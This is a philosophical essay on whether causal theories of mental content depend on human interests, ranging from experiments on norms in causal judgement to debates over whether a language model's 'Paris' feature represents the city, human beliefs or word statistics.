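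Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, quote both philosophers and then ask what purpose picking out causes serves. They call the full pattern of dependence among the events in a situation its *causal structure*. A student who fails a test would have avoided the F if a lion had eaten her teacher, or if she had drunk less the night before. Both facts belong to the causal structure, but only the drinking is worth her attention. Hitchcock and Knobe suggest that the structure contains everything somebody *could* change to get a different result, and that we name as causes the things somebody *should* change.

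What somebody should change obviously depends on people's aims and standards. It is much less obvious that the causal structure does.

### A graph of the naming machine

Popper's machine that says "Mike" when it detects a ginger cat is simple enough to draw. Each arrow means "causes":

```
designer → wiring ─────────┐
cat → light → image ───────┼─→ inner state ─┬─→ word
power supply ──┬───────────┘                │
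               └────────────────────────────┘
```

James Woodward's *interventionism* is one account of what such arrows mean. Franklin-Hall (2014) explains in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* that, on this account, X causes Y if, in some background circumstances, a possible intervention on X would change Y. An intervention, like an ideal experiment, changes X directly and affects Y, if at all, only through X. If someone tripped over the power cable while taking the cat away, we couldn't learn from the machine's silence whether the cat had any effect on it.

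The definition of an intervention doesn't require a person with a purpose, although the word suggests one. Hitchcock and Knobe point out that there are causal relations in astrophysics, where no human being could interfere. A falling branch that cut the power cable would count as an intervention, just as an engineer cutting it would.

Now give each item in the graph the value 1 if it is present or working and 0 if it isn't. For the wiring, 1 means that the designer connected the machine to respond to ginger cats. Then

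$$\text{inner state} = \text{image} \times \text{wiring} \times \text{power}, \qquad \text{word} = \text{inner state} \times \text{power}$$

Suppose that everything has the value 1, so Mike is in front of the lens and the machine says "Mike". We can work out what various changes would do:

| Change | Inner state | Word |
|---|---|---|
| Take the cat away | 0 | 0 |
| Cut the power | 0 | 0 |
| Rewire the machine to ignore ginger cats | 0 | 0 |
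| Disconnect the loudspeaker | 1 | 0 |
| Take the cat away but project its image onto the sensor | 1 | 1 |
| Leave the cat but cover the sensor | 0 | 0 |

These results don't depend on what anybody wants to know. Disconnecting the loudspeaker stops the word but leaves the cat where it is, so the direction of the arrows isn't up to us either. The last two rows show that once we fix the image, the cat makes no further difference.

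We do choose what to put in the graph. We could treat the light and the image as one item, or leave out the designer. On Woodward's account, the items are *variables*, and a variable can be anything that can take at least two values.

We also choose what to contrast a cause with. If the mat had been empty, the machine would have been silent, but if another ginger cat had been there instead of Mike, it would still have said "Mike". So the machine said "Mike" because Mike was there rather than no cat, but not because Mike was there rather than the other cat. Both statements are true, even if we care about only one of them.

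Finally, we choose which item to call "the cause". If the machine has been dead for a week and says "Mike" just after its owner replaces a fuse, the owner may well say that the new fuse was the cause. The first three rows of the table give no reason to call the cat the cause instead. So interventionism makes it plausible that causal relations hold independently of our interests, but the cat is still only one of several causes.

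### The professor and the missing pens

Psychologists and philosophers have tested how people choose among causes. In *Causal judgment and moral judgment*, Knobe and Fraser (2008) used a story about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take the pens and professors are not, though professors often do. One morning an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen, and later the receptionist needs to write down an important message but has no pens left. Each participant rated one of two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average was 5.2 for the statement that Professor Smith caused the problem and 2.8 for the statement that the assistant did.

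The participants may just have been blaming the professor, so Hitchcock and Knobe looked for cases in which someone or something departs from a norm but nobody deserves blame. Their study had 3,422 participants, of whom 327 said they were philosophy professors or had doctorates in philosophy.

In one story, a hospital patient can receive a drug only if a pharmacist and a doctor both sign. The pharmacist signs as usual. The doctor signs although hospital policy forbids using the drug for this condition, and the patient recovers. Participants gave an average of 3.9 out of 7 to the statement that the doctor's decision caused the recovery, and 2.5 to the same statement about the pharmacist. In another story, a machine short-circuits if a black wire and a red wire both touch the battery. Only the black wire is supposed to touch it, but one day both do. Participants rated the red wire 4.9 as the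 cause and the black wire 2.7. The philosophers also favoured the doctor and the red wire.

The doctor's 3.9 is slightly below the middle of the scale, so on average participants didn't agree that his decision caused the recovery, though they disagreed less than in the pharmacist's case. An earlier experiment by Knobe had a similar result. Lauren's job was to oil a machine and Jane's was not, and the machine broke down because nobody oiled it. On a scale from 0 to 6, with 35 participants rating each statement, the average rating was 3.34 for the statement that Lauren caused the breakdown and 0.37 for the statement that Jane did.

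Hitchcock and Knobe attribute the pattern to the alternatives people consider. When something abnormal happens, we readily imagine something more normal happening instead, and if that would have prevented the outcome, we call the abnormal event a cause. They think this habit is useful because it is usually better to stop the professor from taking pens than to stop the assistant.

Other researchers interpret the pen case differently. *Two types of typicality* assumes that when people say an agent caused something, they usually mean something closer to "the agent is responsible for it". The paper derives predictions from this view but doesn't argue for it directly. If the view is right, the participants weren't using "cause" in the sense that concerns causal theorists of content. Kirfel and Phillips (2022) write in *The Pervasive Impact of Ignorance* that hardly anyone now disputes that norms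 affect such judgements, and that the debate is about why.

FORRT's replication record *Causation, Norm Violation, and Culpable Control* lists one attempt, by Cova and colleagues, to repeat a 2011 study by Alicke, Rose and Bloom. They did not find the original effect. This doesn't show that Knobe and Fraser's pen result is wrong, because theirs was a different study, but it is a reason not to rely on any one experiment in this field.

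### What the experiments leave open

In the wire story, the participants know that the short circuit needs both wires. The two wires have the same place in the causal structure, and only the norm distinguishes them. So the difference of 2.2 points is good evidence that people's judgements depend on something besides causal structure, but it can't be evidence that the structure changes with the norm, because the structure is held fixed in the story.

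Some philosophers nevertheless hold that whether a factor breaks a norm helps determine whether it is a cause, and not only whether we would call it one. McDonald, in *Norms in Actual Causation*, thinks they have moved too quickly from how people judge causes to what causation is. Many of the norms in these experiments are human conventions, and most of us believe that causes would have operated in much the same way if humans had never evolved. An event can also be normal by one standard and abnormal by another, and someone would then have to decide which standard counts.

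McDonald proposes that one event causes another only relative to a range of alternatives. The professor is a cause of the problem with the message relative to a morning on which only the assistant takes a pen, because the problem doesn't arise then. The assistant is a cause relative to a morning on which only the professor takes one. Norms lead us to think first of the morning on which the professor doesn't take a pen. On McDonald's view, both causal relations hold independently of us, though which of them is useful depends on us.

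This view has more trouble with cases like one from Hitchcock and Knobe, in which Assassin poisons Victim's drink, but Backup would have done it if Assassin hadn't. Victim would have died anyway, yet Assassin clearly killed him. On some theories, he counts as the cause because the death would depend on him in a more normal situation, one without Backup. That seems to bring norms back into the causal relation. McDonald's approach suggests instead that the death depends on Assassin relative to alternatives in which Backup does nothing, whether or not those alternatives are normal.

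A causal theory of content can probably avoid the problem. Even without the first dog, Ann might have formed the same belief that evening because of a second dog behind it. But the theory is about how dogs affect states of this kind, not about which dog caused the belief on one occasion. For causation between kinds of things, Woodward requires only that an intervention would make a difference in *some* circumstances, and these can include an evening with only one dog.

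Even if causation did depend on norms, a causal theory of content would be circular only if those norms depended on somebody's thoughts. Hitchcock and Knobe include "norms of proper functioning" for organisms among the norms that influence our causal judgements. On an etiological account of function, a heart that doesn't pump violates such a norm whether or not anyone has ever thought about hearts.

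### Scarlet, red and everything else

Some causes may be better candidates than others for reasons that don't depend on our interests. Franklin-Hall (2015), in *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy*, thinks there can be a principled way to decide which causes to mention and which to treat as background, though she says most philosophers since Mill have thought that only practical considerations could decide this. Woodward (2009), in *Causation in Biology*, says causal relations differ in what he calls proportionality, stability and specificity.

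A cause is *proportional* to its effect when changes in one correspond to changes in the other and the description of the cause has no irrelevant detail. The idea comes from Stephen Yablo's example of a pigeon that is trained to peck at anything red and pecks at a scarlet target. Woodward prefers to say that it pecked because the target was red, not because it was scarlet, since it would still have pecked at another shade of red but not at another colour.

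Franklin-Hall objects that the rule doesn't select "red" if we are free to choose the variables. Take a variable with two values, *scarlet* and *cyan*. The pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so its pecking changes whenever the variable does, and "scarlet" passes the test as well as "red" does. We could require the variable to cover all the ways in which the effect might come about or fail to. But the pigeon would also peck if someone gave it food, tickled its chin or stimulated its brain with electricity, so the best cause would then be *red or food or tickling or electrical stimulation*, which nobody would offer as an explanation.

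This looks very much like the disjunction problem. By the same reasoning, the best cause of Ann's belief would be *dog or fox at a distance or electrode*. So a causal theorist can't exclude the fox just by using the interventionist's standard for a good cause.

One could also require causal relations to be *stable*, meaning that they continue to hold when background conditions change. Red targets make the pigeon peck only if there is light and the pigeon's optic nerves are intact. The relation between the long list and pecking depends on those conditions and also on whatever food and tickling require, so it is less stable. But Franklin-Hall shows that we can build the background conditions into the variable, as in *red in good light with intact nerves, or food with enough air to carry the smell*, and so on. No change in the background could then disturb the relation, so the long list would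 again be preferred.

She concludes that interventionists must restrict which variables are allowed. They could require variables to stand for natural properties, which she finds little better than copying what scientists already do, or look for a pragmatic restriction. Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, disagrees, arguing that interventionism already explains why we prefer moderately abstract explanations, because they balance specificity and generality.

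Even if Blanchard is right, proportionality mostly helps us choose between descriptions of the same thing. Scarlet and red are two descriptions of the same target, as *dog* and *mammal* are two descriptions of the animal in Ann's field. Franklin-Hall restricts her discussion of proportionality to such finer and coarser descriptions, and she notes that an earlier and a later event in a chain are distinct variables. So proportionality might help to explain why Ann represents the animal as a dog, but it doesn't explain why she represents the animal and not her retina.

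Stability does apply to the links of a chain, but it picks out the wrong one. The cat causes the machine to speak only if there is light and the lens is clean. Once the image is on the sensor, it causes the machine to speak whether or not those conditions still hold.

### Switches and dials

*Specificity* is more useful for excluding the power supply. Woodward connects it with how close a causal relation comes to the ideal of one cause for each effect. Calcott (2017), in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*, uses it to distinguish instructive from permissive causes in biology. A protein may trigger the growth of a whole body part, but it only permits the process, as a switch does, and other causes determine what grows.

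Suppose that a better version of Popper's machine has a different name for each of eight cats. With the power on, changing the cat changes which name we hear. Cutting the power only replaces the name with silence. We can measure the difference in bits. If each of the eight cats is equally likely to be in front of the lens, the choice of cat determines

$$\log_2 8 = 3 \text{ bits}$$

of what the machine says. With a particular cat in place, and the power equally likely to be on or off, the power determines only $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. So in this machine the cat is more like a dial and the power supply more like a switch.

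In Popper's original machine, however, the cat and the power each determine at most one bit, because there is only one word to turn on or off. Even in the better machine, the image is at least as specific as the cat. If there are eight types of image, one for each cat, the image also determines 3 bits. The numbers depend, too, on how likely we take each setting to be. If the power were almost always on, it would determine far less than one bit.

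Ken Waters proposed another way to exclude the power supply, by asking what actually varies. If cats came and went all day while the power stayed on and nobody touched the wiring, the cats made an actual difference to when the machine spoke and the power did not. We noticed the same contrast earlier between the dog, which comes and goes with Ann's belief, and her eyes, which are there all day.

But what varies depends on the cases we compare. The power would vary too during a year with frequent power cuts, and the wiring would vary most across a factory of machines that different designers wired for different animals. If we choose the comparison because of what we want to explain, then what we count as the cause still depends on our interests.

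For Ann, though, her learning history might determine which cases to compare, rather than an observer. Suppose she learned to recognise dogs over a few years, as feedback from particular encounters changed her brain. Those encounters shaped her state, whoever later studies it. Dogs and the light reaching her eyes varied across the encounters, while oxygen didn't. So this comparison, like specificity, excludes some background conditions, such as oxygen, but not the nearer links in the causal chain, such as the light.

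### Putnam's answer to Chomsky

Putnam had said that whether one thing explains another depends on our interests. Noam Chomsky objected that this makes truth absurdly changeable, because what counts as correct in linguistics today will be false tomorrow, when linguists have other interests.

In *Materialism and Relativism*, Putnam answers that Chomsky seems to assume that we can choose our interests at will and that nobody can criticise an interest as unreasonable. Putnam rejects both assumptions. The language we speak reflects interests that we didn't choose. We can also argue about whether an interest is relevant. If a Marxist says that capitalism caused John's heart attack, we are likely to scoff, but a good argument might change our minds. No general formula settles such disputes, but Putnam doesn't think this makes the answers subjective.

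He also denies that the statements about John conflict. If someone complains that yesterday we blamed John's habits and today we blame his blood pressure, we can restate both claims. John would not have had the heart attack if he had followed his doctor's advice, even with his high blood pressure, and he would not have had it if his blood pressure had been normal, even with his bad habits. Both claims can be true at the same time, whichever day we make them.

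This is a good reply to Chomsky, but it doesn't help a causal theorist who relies on the everyday notion of a cause. Reasonable interests have content just as arbitrary ones do. If Ann's belief were about a dog only because reasonable people would cite the dog as its cause, we would still need to explain how those people can think about dogs.

Putnam's restatements help the causal theorist more than he intends. Once we say which factor we are changing and what we are keeping fixed, the word "cause" disappears, and the apparent disagreement disappears with it. We are left with two claims about what would have happened, which is the kind of claim interventionists use.

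Putnam would answer that such claims also involve our interests, because we have to judge which imagined situations are relevant, as with the lump of sugar in his coffee.

However, in *A Theory of Reference*, Putnam makes an exception for what he calls *strict* counterfactuals, whose consequents follow from their antecedents by the laws of physics alone. For these, the only situations that matter are those that obey the same laws, so nobody has to judge which are too far-fetched. The claim that the sugar would have dissolved isn't strict because it leaves so much unstated. But if we described the sugar, the coffee and everything else nearby in enough physical detail, the laws would determine what happened next, or at least how probable each result was. The same is true of the naming machine. We could never write out such a description, but the laws apply whether or not we do. So it seems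 Putnam should accept that at least some facts about what would happen don't depend on a speaker's interests.

He might say that this divides the world into a part independent of us and a part we contribute, a division he regards as a mistake. But he also says that our choices and interests don't by themselves determine whether what we say is true. The causal theorist needs little more than this. We decide to talk about the cat and the power supply, and the machine's behaviour then makes what we say true or false.

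### Whether the theory is circular

A theorist's interest in cats may explain why she includes a cat in her graph, but it doesn't explain why the machine goes quiet when the cat leaves.

On a theory where a state is about whichever of its causes people would naturally mention, people's interests are part of what gives the state its content, and the theory is circular in the way Feser describes. Another theory might be that a state is about the last thing that all the routes to it share. A philosopher may have wanted to get the right answer about dogs when she thought of this condition, but her wish isn't part of the condition. Whether the condition applies to a toad in a world without philosophers depends on how light reaches the toad.

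So circularity doesn't follow from the fact that what we call "the cause" varies with our interests, or that every causal explanation has an author who wanted to explain something. Shea's theory requires that a rat found food because of where the food was, and that this would be true even if nobody had ever been interested in rats. On an interventionist account, the claim about the rat is true if moving the food, while leaving the rat and the maze alone, would have made the same route fail, which seems to be a fact about the maze.

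This removes one reason for step 3 of the argument against causal theories, the claim that causal facts alone don't single out the dog, but it doesn't show that step 3 is false. The cat, the image and the power supply all stand in causal relations to the machine's inner state, and these relations are equally independent of us. McDonald's view even implies that no range of alternatives is privileged over the others. A theorist still has to say which of these relations gives a state its content.

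Franklin-Hall's objection shows how our interests could still enter a theory of content. A theory that doesn't limit which variables it uses has to allow *dog or fox at a distance or electrode* as a cause, along with scarlet-or-cyan variables for every case. If the theorist excludes these because scientists or ordinary people find them useless, then our interests help to determine content, and the theory is circular after all. To avoid this, she has to appeal either to something like the natural properties that Franklin-Hall distrusts, or to what made a difference to the creature while selection or learning shaped its states. Schulte takes the first option in saying that perception represents its most natural normal cause. Millikan, Neander and Shea rely more on the second, which seems safer because a creature's past successes and failures don't depend on which variables we find convenient.

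## What a language model's features could be about

A language model is shaped by training instead of evolution, and its weights have their present values because those values improved its results. If this training history gives the model's features functions, those functions might determine which link in the causal chain each feature is about, regardless of what interests the people who study the model. Several philosophers have recently applied teleosemantics to language models in this way. They largely agree on how the models work, but some conclude that a feature that responds to text about Paris can be about the city, while others conclude that it is about what people believe or how they use words.

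### From dogs to labels and from Paris to tokens

An image classifier is a network that takes in the pixels of a picture and produces a label such as "dog". Its causal chain is much like Ann's. A dog reflects light, a camera turns the light into pixels, and the pixels produce activations in one layer after another. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) describe how early layers may respond to edges and later ones to parts of objects. They argue that correlations alone can't determine what an activation represents, for the same reasons that raised problems for the crude causal theory.

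A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and people come between the tokens and the world at two points:

```
dog → light → pixels → activations → label

                ┌─→ training texts → weights ─┐
Paris → people ─┤                             ├─→ activations → next token
                └─→ prompt → tokens ──────────┘
```

The upper route is the model's training, and the lower one is its use on a particular occasion. If we remove the dog from the image, the classifier's "dog" activation stops. We can't do the same with Paris, which exists whatever anyone types. Dretske's definition of information excludes anything that was already certain, so by that definition no feature carries the information that Paris exists. Whether the text concerns Paris does vary from one prompt to the next. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world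 representational content in Large Language Models?*, mentions a related difficulty for informational theories. People often write about things that are absent, past, future or invented, so the use of a word is poor evidence that the thing it refers to is present.

Paris affects the feature mainly through the text the model was trained on. If the Eiffel Tower had been in Lyon, people would have written that it was, and training would have produced different weights. So Paris is one of the causes that shaped the feature, but it doesn't trigger the feature on each occasion the way the dog triggers Ann's belief.

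### Four things the feature could be about

Suppose that researchers find a feature that is active on text about Paris. There are at least four things it could be about:

- the city
- what people believe about the city
- the word "Paris"
- the statistics of the contexts in which that word occurs

The word "Paris" is the easiest candidate to separate from the others. If the feature is also active for "the French capital" and inactive for a text about Paris Hilton, it is probably not about the word.

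We can separate the city from the statistics with a case that Williams describes. Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, and for a while hardly anyone hears about it. A language model still completes "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". The model has made a mistake if its task is to name the capital, but it has succeeded if its task is to predict how people will finish the sentence. We can extend the case to separate beliefs from statistics by supposing that everyone then hears the news on the radio, but nobody has written it down yet. "Warsaw" then matches what people have written but not what they believe.

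A Paris feature is more like a name than a sentence, so it can't be wrong about a capital by itself. The mistake would belong to a larger state that combines it with other features. But whether that state is wrong depends partly on whether the Paris feature stands for a city or for a pattern in texts.

### What next-token prediction selects for

In *pre-training*, which is usually by far the largest stage of training, the model receives the beginning of a text and gives each possible next token a probability. Its error, or *loss*, at that point in the text is

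$$L = -\log P(\text{actual next token} \mid \text{preceding text})$$

Suppose that after "The capital of France is" the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8 and "Lyon" a probability of 0.01. If the text continues with "Paris", the loss is about 0.22 (using natural logarithms). If the writer mistakenly wrote "Lyon", the loss is about 4.6, and training makes "Lyon" more probable in that context. The location of the French government affects the loss only through what people write.

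Training then changes each weight $w$ a little in the direction that would have reduced the loss:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, call this a form of artificial selection, and say that a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in reducing the loss. It isn't quite like natural selection. No population of networks competes to leave descendants, and the method calculates which way to move a weight instead of trying several values and keeping the best. But Shea already counts learning from feedback as a process that can create functions, and the weights do have their values because of how such values affect the model's predictions. So it seems reasonable to say that training can give features functions. Some features might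 still be by-products, like the noise of the heart, and these would have no function even if they correlated well with something.

If a feature does have a function, we still need to know which one. In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory applies a theory like Millikan's to a particular algorithm for producing word embeddings, which are vectors that stand for words. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, explains one common method, in which a small network learns to predict missing words from the surrounding text, and some of its weights then serve as the vectors. In Millikan's terms, the consumer of such a vector is the part of the network that makes the prediction. This consumer can succeed in the usual way only if the vector corresponds to the contexts in which the word appears, and Mallory concludes that the embedding describes facts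 about these contexts.

On Mallory's account, embeddings both describe something and direct the systems that use them. Millikan calls such representations "pushmi-pullyu". A beaver's splash is one example, because it both signals danger and directs other beavers to dive. But Mallory distinguishes the content of an embedding from the contents of its features, so even if the vector for "Paris" describes the contexts in which the word appears, we need a separate argument about what a feature inside a large model represents.

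*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, extends this kind of conclusion to activation vectors and features in general. It argues that in a model that has only been pre-trained, they represent co-occurrence statistics, which are facts about which words occur together and how often. Shea's theory suggests a good reason for this view. The feature's match with the statistics directly explains why the model predicts well, while its match with the city explains this only if we add that the city affected what people wrote.

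Grindrod also thinks that pre-training doesn't give a model functions that involve the world. We could train a model on a sophisticated artificial language in which no expression refers to anything, and it would presumably learn to predict that language well. So successful prediction doesn't require the text to be about anything. But when the text is about something, training could still give the model functions that involve the world. A frog raised on cardboard flies would learn to snap at cardboard, but we couldn't infer from this what a wild frog's state represents.

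In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that for an internal state to refer to something, it must carry information about that thing and have a history that gives it the function of doing so. They accept that the *proximate* function of a language model is to predict tokens, and that its standards of success lie within language. In a post about the final version of the paper, however, they suggest that prediction alone may be enough in limited domains such as board games. A list of moves fixes the position on the board, and the position fixes which moves are legal next, so training might favour an internal state because it tracks the position.

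This seems right, but a board game is very different from Paris. A position determines exactly which moves are legal, while no short list of facts about Paris determines what people will write about it. It is also unclear whether the position counts as something outside the text. Goldstein and Levinstein remark that the rules of such a game are essentially a kind of language, in which some moves are grammatical and others aren't. A program could generate the lists of moves without a board. So the example is good evidence that next-token prediction can select for structure behind a text, but weaker evidence that it can select for a city.

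### What a rater's approval selects for

Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on *fine-tuning*, the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot. In a common version called reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model gives several answers to each prompt, and people rank them by standards such as honesty and harmlessness. A second network learns to predict these rankings. Further training then adjusts the model so that its answers get high scores from the second network.

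If the raters prefer true answers, features that help the model give true answers will tend to persist for that reason. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the model acquires the *ultimate* function of saying true things by predicting tokens. When it names the wrong capital, it fails at that function, even if it chose the most probable next word. On this view, the Paris feature can be about Paris. Williams agrees that this kind of fine-tuning can make truth part of a model's task, because it disfavors false answers for being false.

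*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues instead that fine-tuning redirects a model's features towards human beliefs. For example, a rater who thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia will rank the answer "Sydney" highly, and training will favour whatever helped to produce it. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) similarly argues that text-only models have access to truths about the world only through the people who provide the texts and the feedback, and that these people can easily distort those truths.

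Both sides accept the same causal chain, in which a fact about Australia affects a rater's belief, the belief affects a ranking, and the ranking affects the weights. This is the distality problem again, except that the links are steps in the model's training rather than in its perception.

Neander's answer to the distality problem does not help much here. Her test for what a toad's perceptual state is about depends on what the toad's ancestors gained from. A feature in a language model persists if the raters approve of the answers it contributes to, whether or not these are true, so her test seems to imply that the feature is about the raters' beliefs rather than the city. Companies certainly hire raters as a means of rewarding truth, but that purpose is an intention with its own content, which her test does not use.

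Shea's condition has the same result if training stabilises approval. A match between the feature and the raters' beliefs then explains success directly, while a match with the city explains it only if we add that the raters know about the city. Coelho Mollo and Millière need the stabilised outcome to be *true answers*. Training may stabilise both when raters are well informed and check their facts, but approval is still the nearer link in the causal chain.

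The claim that a feature represents human beliefs is also ambiguous. It could mean that the feature is about beliefs, as a psychologist's thoughts are, or that it has the same content as the beliefs. People's beliefs about Paris are about Paris, so on the second reading a feature that represents those beliefs would be about Paris too. Similarly, if Ann tells a friend that there is a dog in the field, the friend comes to believe something about a dog, not about Ann's mind.

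Coelho Mollo and Millière make a similar comparison with enriched uranium. Most of us have never been near any and know about it only through what others have said and written, but our thoughts are still about uranium. They think a language model is one more link in such a chain of testimony. The comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks an indirect causal chain can't give a state content. However, a person who learns about uranium from a book already has many thoughts that get their content in other ways, and she can use what she learns outside of conversation, for instance by staying away from a certain building. A text-only model starts with nothing like this. So the comparison doesn't show that the model's states are about uranium as the reader's thoughts are, since the model might only pass on testimony, as the book does.

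Grindrod objects instead that large pre-trained models such as GPT-3 already had the impressive abilities that make us wonder whether they mean anything. It would be odd, then, if fine-tuning, a relatively marginal stage of training, made the difference between having content and having none. But teleosemanticists don't generally tie content to impressive behaviour. On most of their theories, even Swampman's fluent talk means nothing. Anyone who accepts that should not be surprised if a minor stage of training determines whether a model has content.

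I think a better, related worry is that fine-tuning may not select the Paris feature at all. Pre-training presumably produced the feature, and fine-tuning may have left it unchanged. Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument requires that the feature persisted *because* it helped the model give true answers.

### Whether a task made of text can involve the world

In a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, two people on separate desert islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers one person in the other's place. Even if its replies to messages about coconuts are always sensible, the octopus doesn't seem to be talking about coconuts, because it has never connected the signals with them.

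Coelho Mollo and Millière reply with a thought experiment. Suppose that implants record everything that millions of people see, hear and do throughout their lives, and a network learns to predict the next few seconds of such recordings. It would connect the word "coconut" with the look and feel of coconuts, but it would have access only to recordings, never to a coconut. So if the octopus's problem is that it has only signals, giving it pictures and sounds would not solve it. They conclude that reference depends on whether training selected a state for carrying information about the thing, and that neither extra senses nor a body is necessary or sufficient.

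Coelho Mollo and Millière add that newer robot-control systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, are a more interesting case because their training connects perception with action. Some of their internal states persist because they help the robot change its surroundings in a certain way. If a robot learns by trying to pick up real cups, its success doesn't have to depend on anyone's opinion. This avoids the difficulty about raters, but it doesn't help explain what a chatbot's Paris feature is about.

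Williams looks for a connection with the world in *structural correspondence*, which means that relations among internal states match relations among other things. For example, the step from the vector for France to the vector for Paris may be roughly the same as the step from Poland to Warsaw:

$$v(\text{Paris}) - v(\text{France}) \approx v(\text{Warsaw}) - v(\text{Poland})$$

A map works in a similar way. But correspondences of this kind are very common. The distances between some points in the space of a frog's neural activity might happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but that would not make the frog's state about asteroids. Williams therefore requires the system to *exploit* the correspondence. The internal relations must affect what the system does next, and its success must depend on how well those relations match the ones outside.

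There is some evidence that relations of this kind affect a model's output. Williams describes an experiment by Merullo and colleagues, who extracted the vector that a model added when it went from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector while the model processed "China" tended to shift the output towards "Beijing", and with "Somalia" towards "Mogadishu". The vector had no effect in 37% of cases, so it is at best part of the mechanism.

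It is harder to show that the model's success depends on a match with the real world. The same vectors could match patterns in how people use the words "France" and "Paris", which resemble the facts about capitals because people mostly write the truth. Williams says the overall task doesn't determine which match matters. Even a model whose only task is to predict text might work out the true capital as an intermediate step. For instance, to continue a text in the style of someone who knows little geography, it could start from the true answer and then change it.

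Williams suggests an experiment that could decide the matter. Researchers could change a model's vectors to fit either the facts or the statistics better, and see which change improves its results more. Australia would be a useful case because people may well mention it more often with Sydney than with its capital, Canberra. Better results would mean more probable continuations for a purely pre-trained model and more truthful answers for a fine-tuned one. So a text-only task can in principle involve the world, though whether a given model's Paris feature does is an empirical question.

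In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, Cojocariu (2023) argues that teleosemantics does not carry over to language models at all. The theory became credible as an account of animals such as frogs, which can go hungry if they make a mistake. A frog's ancestors faced selection in the world itself, and their own needs determined what counted as success. A language model is trained on text. It succeeds by producing suitable language, and the raters' knowledge determines what counts as success. Cojocariu says that the model's only connection with the world therefore comes from the raters.

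The borrowing doesn't settle the question by itself. People also supplied the labels an image classifier learned from, and few would conclude from this alone that none of its states could be about dogs. But light from real dogs reaches the classifier's camera, so it has a connection with dogs that doesn't depend on the labels. A text-only model depends on people for both its inputs and its standards of success, and Cojocariu is right that no frog does.

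In one of Cojocariu's examples, settlers on Mars bring a language model from Earth. They soon use words like "outside" differently, because going outside can now kill them, but the model may still recommend stepping outside for fresh air. Cojocariu takes this to show that the model's states track text about a world rather than the world itself. The example certainly shows that the model is out of date, but someone who left Paris in 1990 may also have outdated beliefs about Paris, and those beliefs are still about the city. Similarly, an old map of Earth still represents Earth when someone takes it to Mars, even though it is a bad guide to Mars.

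Cojocariu also compares a language model's states to an AI-generated picture of a cat, which he says has no causal contact with any cat. But image generators usually learn from photographs of real cats, so the picture does have an indirect causal link to them. His underlying objection is that language models lack experience. On his view, an animal first connects with things by encountering them, and words only later attach to that connection. If so, no amount of training on text could make the feature be about Paris. But this argument depends on his view of experience, and it gives a teleosemanticist who rejects that view no reason to deny that training can confer functions.

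### Functions and meanings that come from people

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes to set training history aside. People make and use AI systems for their own purposes, so a system has the function of doing what they design, deploy or use it to do, whatever it learned to do in training. A part of the system then has the function of doing whatever it does that helps the system do this, even if nobody knows about the part. For example, Roman concrete is unusually durable in seawater because certain minerals in it form tiny plates that resist cracking. The Romans wanted durable concrete and knew nothing about the plates, but on this view the minerals still had the function of forming them.

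The paper argues that such *deployment functions* suit the aims of people who study features, who mostly want to know why a model fails at what we now use it for, not what its training once rewarded. The proposal also allows for misrepresentation, as etiological functions do. It avoids the difficulty about raters because people who use a chatbot to find out about Paris want true answers, not answers that some rater would have approved of. A match between the feature and the city would then explain the chatbot's success directly.

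However, these functions depend on people's intentions, so they can't explain where underived content comes from. On this view, the feature has only derived content, like the mercury in a thermometer. If a linguist used the same model only to study how people write about Paris, the feature could come to be about usage without any change inside the model. Its content therefore depends on our interests, as Feser would expect, but whoever labels the feature doesn't get to decide what it is about. Once we know what people use the system for, how the feature contributes to that use is a causal question. The theory isn't circular, as long as human intentions get their content in some other way.

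Grindrod also starts from what people provide, but asks about a model's words rather than its features. In Gareth Evans's account of names, some speakers keep a name connected with its bearer by dealing with the bearer directly, and others use the name without doing so. We all use "Aristotle" in the second way and still refer to Aristotle. Grindrod suggests that a language model can use "Paris" in this way too, since it has stored much of the information that goes with the name. Millikan's theory of language gives a similar result. On her view, people keep reproducing a word because it does something useful for speakers and hearers, and a new occurrence of the word has meaning if that usefulness helps explain why it occurred. An ant's accidental tracing of "Paris" in the sand doesn't meet this condition, but Grindrod argues that a language model's use of the word does, because training made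 the model sensitive to how people have used it.

This account plausibly explains why a chatbot's answer can be about Paris even if nothing inside the chatbot is, but it doesn't explain what the feature is about. The word "Paris" on a printed page refers to the city even though the lever that pressed the type onto the paper does not.

The two kinds of theory can therefore both be right, one about words and the other about features. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a model's internal activations carry information about the world, affect its output, mirror the structure of things outside it and result from a kind of selection. They conclude that the activations refer to things in the world, but leave open exactly which things. Each of the four conditions could hold for patterns in text as well as for the city.

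The positions compare as follows.

| View | What the Paris feature is about |
|---|---|
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | The city, if fine-tuning kept the feature because it helped the model to give true answers |
| *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* | Co-occurrence statistics after pre-training, and human beliefs after fine-tuning |
| Mallory | For the embedding of "Paris", the contexts in which the word appears; the contents of features are a separate matter |
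| Williams | The city, if the model succeeds because its vectors match relations among real places; otherwise perhaps patterns of word use |
| *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* | The city, if carrying information about it is how the feature helps with what people use the model for |
| Goldstein and Levinstein | Something in the world, most naturally the city |
| Grindrod | Probably nothing, though the word "Paris" in the model's output refers to the city |
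| Cojocariu | Not the city; the feature only follows how people use the word |

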